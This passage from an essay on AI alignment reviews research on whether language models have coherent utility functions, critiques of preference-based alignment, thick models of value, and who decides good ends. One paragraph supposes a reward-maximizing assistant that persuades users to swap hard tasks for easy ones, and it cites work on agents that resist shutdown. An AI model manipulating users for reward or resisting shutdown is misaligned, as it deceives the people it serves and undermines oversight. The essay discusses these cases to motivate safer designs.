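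Heylighen also claims that no single utility function could capture the many values a language model has absorbed. *Utility Engineering* (2025) presents evidence to the contrary. The researchers gave language models choices across diverse scenarios and checked whether an internally consistent utility function could fit their stated preferences. More capable models appeared to have more coherent preferences.

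This sort of result could be informative because random answers rarely form a single ranking of many outcomes. With three outcomes, there are eight ways to answer the three questions about which of two outcomes is better, and only two of the eight form a cycle, so a model that answered at random would look consistent three times in four. With ten outcomes, there are 45 questions, and the chance that random answers form a single ranking falls to about one in ten million. If a model's answers came close to a single ranking of many outcomes, something systematic would have to be producing them.

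But that might partly be the way the researchers ask. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, examined a related kind of research, which uses surveys to find out which cultures' values a model shares. They tested three assumptions behind it:

- Stability: the answers reflect the model and not the design of the survey.
- Extrapolability: if a model agrees with a culture on a few issues, it will agree with that culture on others.
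- Steerability: researchers can reliably prompt a model to represent a particular culture's point of view.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the survey methods have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

Both papers could be right. A model might rank ten outcomes consistently when it chooses between pairs, and rank them just as consistently in a different order when it scores them out of 100. We would then have the same problem as with the students' mugs, because we couldn't use consistency to decide which ranking to believe.

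A test that forces a model to pick one of two outcomes would also hide any gaps in its preferences. To find them, researchers would need a small-improvement test like the one for the cellist's job offers.

Both papers appeared in early 2025, and developers have released much more capable models since then. If the trend that *Utility Engineering* describes has continued, the newer models should be more consistent, but we would need new tests to know. More consistency could make a model better at pursuing a bad end, so *Utility Engineering* proposes that researchers study which values models have and learn to control them, as well as measure how consistent those values are.

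### What could replace preference?

Even if every advanced system maximized expected utility, its designers would still have to decide what it should maximize. Many try to use people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers. The developers fit a reward function to these comparisons, then train the model to earn a high reward.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach "preferentist". They object to the economic model it relies on, in which the probability that someone makes a choice c depends on its expected utility:

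P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

Here β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person nearly always picks the option with the most utility.

Suppose Jack, who has asked for medical help to stop smoking, accepts a cigarette nine times out of ten. With β at 1, accepting must have about 2.2 more utility for him than refusing, because e^2.2 is about 9. An assistant that relied on this calculation would buy him cigarettes. But his behaviour also fits a β of −1 and a utility 2.2 higher for refusing, in which case Jack tends to choose whatever he wants less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out such readings. Deciding between them requires assumptions about Jack that can't be drawn from his choices alone.

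They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards that fit their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A good assistant would presumably give weight to Jack's request for help. This standard goes beyond thin rationality, because a system could pursue Jack's apparent preference with perfect consistency and still be a bad assistant.

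Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also see a use for incomplete preferences. Suppose an assistant gets 1 unit of reward for an easy task and 0.6 for a hard one, and maximizes its total for the day. It gains 0.4 whenever it persuades a user to replace a hard task with an easy one. If it instead ranked different ways of doing the same tasks, but had no preference between days with different tasks, even when one would bring more reward, it would do each task well without a reason to influence which tasks it gets. The idea builds on Thornley's later work on agents that neither seek nor resist being shut down. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't clear how to build such preferences into a system at scale. If someone can, the incompleteness that economists usually want to remove would help make the system safe.

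Edelman and colleagues are concerned with institutions as well as AI systems. A person's wish for meaningful connection can become a measure of engagement on a social media platform, and then a revenue figure for the company. They don't think writing principles in plain language is enough to prevent this. If a developer tells a model to be helpful and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction doesn't settle what the model should do.

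Edelman and colleagues recommend what they call thick models of value, which record why people care about something and try to separate values from addictions and fads. In one early example, a language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A vote between two answers would probably split people into opposing groups. The interviewees were instead asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether it was kind or supportive. Edelman and colleagues say this approach is still mostly theoretical.

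They compare it to a grammar, which limits how people express their values without choosing the values for them. But some of the limits do involve choosing values. One version counts something as a value only if it is part of living well, which excludes wealth because it is only a means. The man who wants to ruin his rival could answer that revenge is part of living well in a family like his. If the interviewers record this as a value, their method has hardly restricted his ends. If they leave it out, they have judged his end and need to defend that judgment.

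*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most of them don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. The sample may exaggerate how common this is, because its papers all cite at least one of four influential works, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and researchers who work with preferences are especially likely to cite them. Still, Smart and colleagues are right that a designer who substitutes preferences for values has taken a position on what values are.

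### Who decides what a good end is?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) agrees that designers can't avoid moral questions by having a system learn from what people do. They would still have to decide whose behaviour to include, and people can be mistaken about what they ought to do. But because people's moral beliefs differ so widely, he thinks the main task is to find fair principles that they could still endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral principles and build them into AI.

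This is a serious problem for anyone who wants AI systems to follow a substantive standard of rationality. Parfit and Street disagreed about whether it is irrational to be indifferent to agony on future Tuesdays, and most questions about how to live are much harder. A company that settled those questions for millions of users would be imposing its own answers, even if some were correct.

Disagreement is a reason for designers to be cautious about contested ideals, but it doesn't follow that their systems should serve any end a user has. People who disagree about religion can agree that a hospital robot shouldn't poison patients. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely on this sort of agreement when they base standards on social roles. Agreement will be harder to reach in other cases. One parent may think a good assistant would suggest that the girl talk to her pastor, while another thinks it would tell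 her where the nearest clinic is.

Gabriel also doubts that designers can develop the technical methods first and add whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning suits moral theories that require maximizing something, such as happiness. It is less clear how the method could accommodate rights that no amount of benefit to others can outweigh. So designers who adopt a maximizing model because it seems neutral may already be favouring some moral views over others.

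Gabriel's own proposal isn't neutral either, since someone who wants to dominate other people doesn't want fair principles. Anderson's view faces the same problem with a racist who denies that the people he despises have equal authority. But designers don't have to convince such a person that his ends are irrational before refusing to serve them. They need a moral reason to refuse, and even a Humean, who thinks no end is contrary to reason, can have one.
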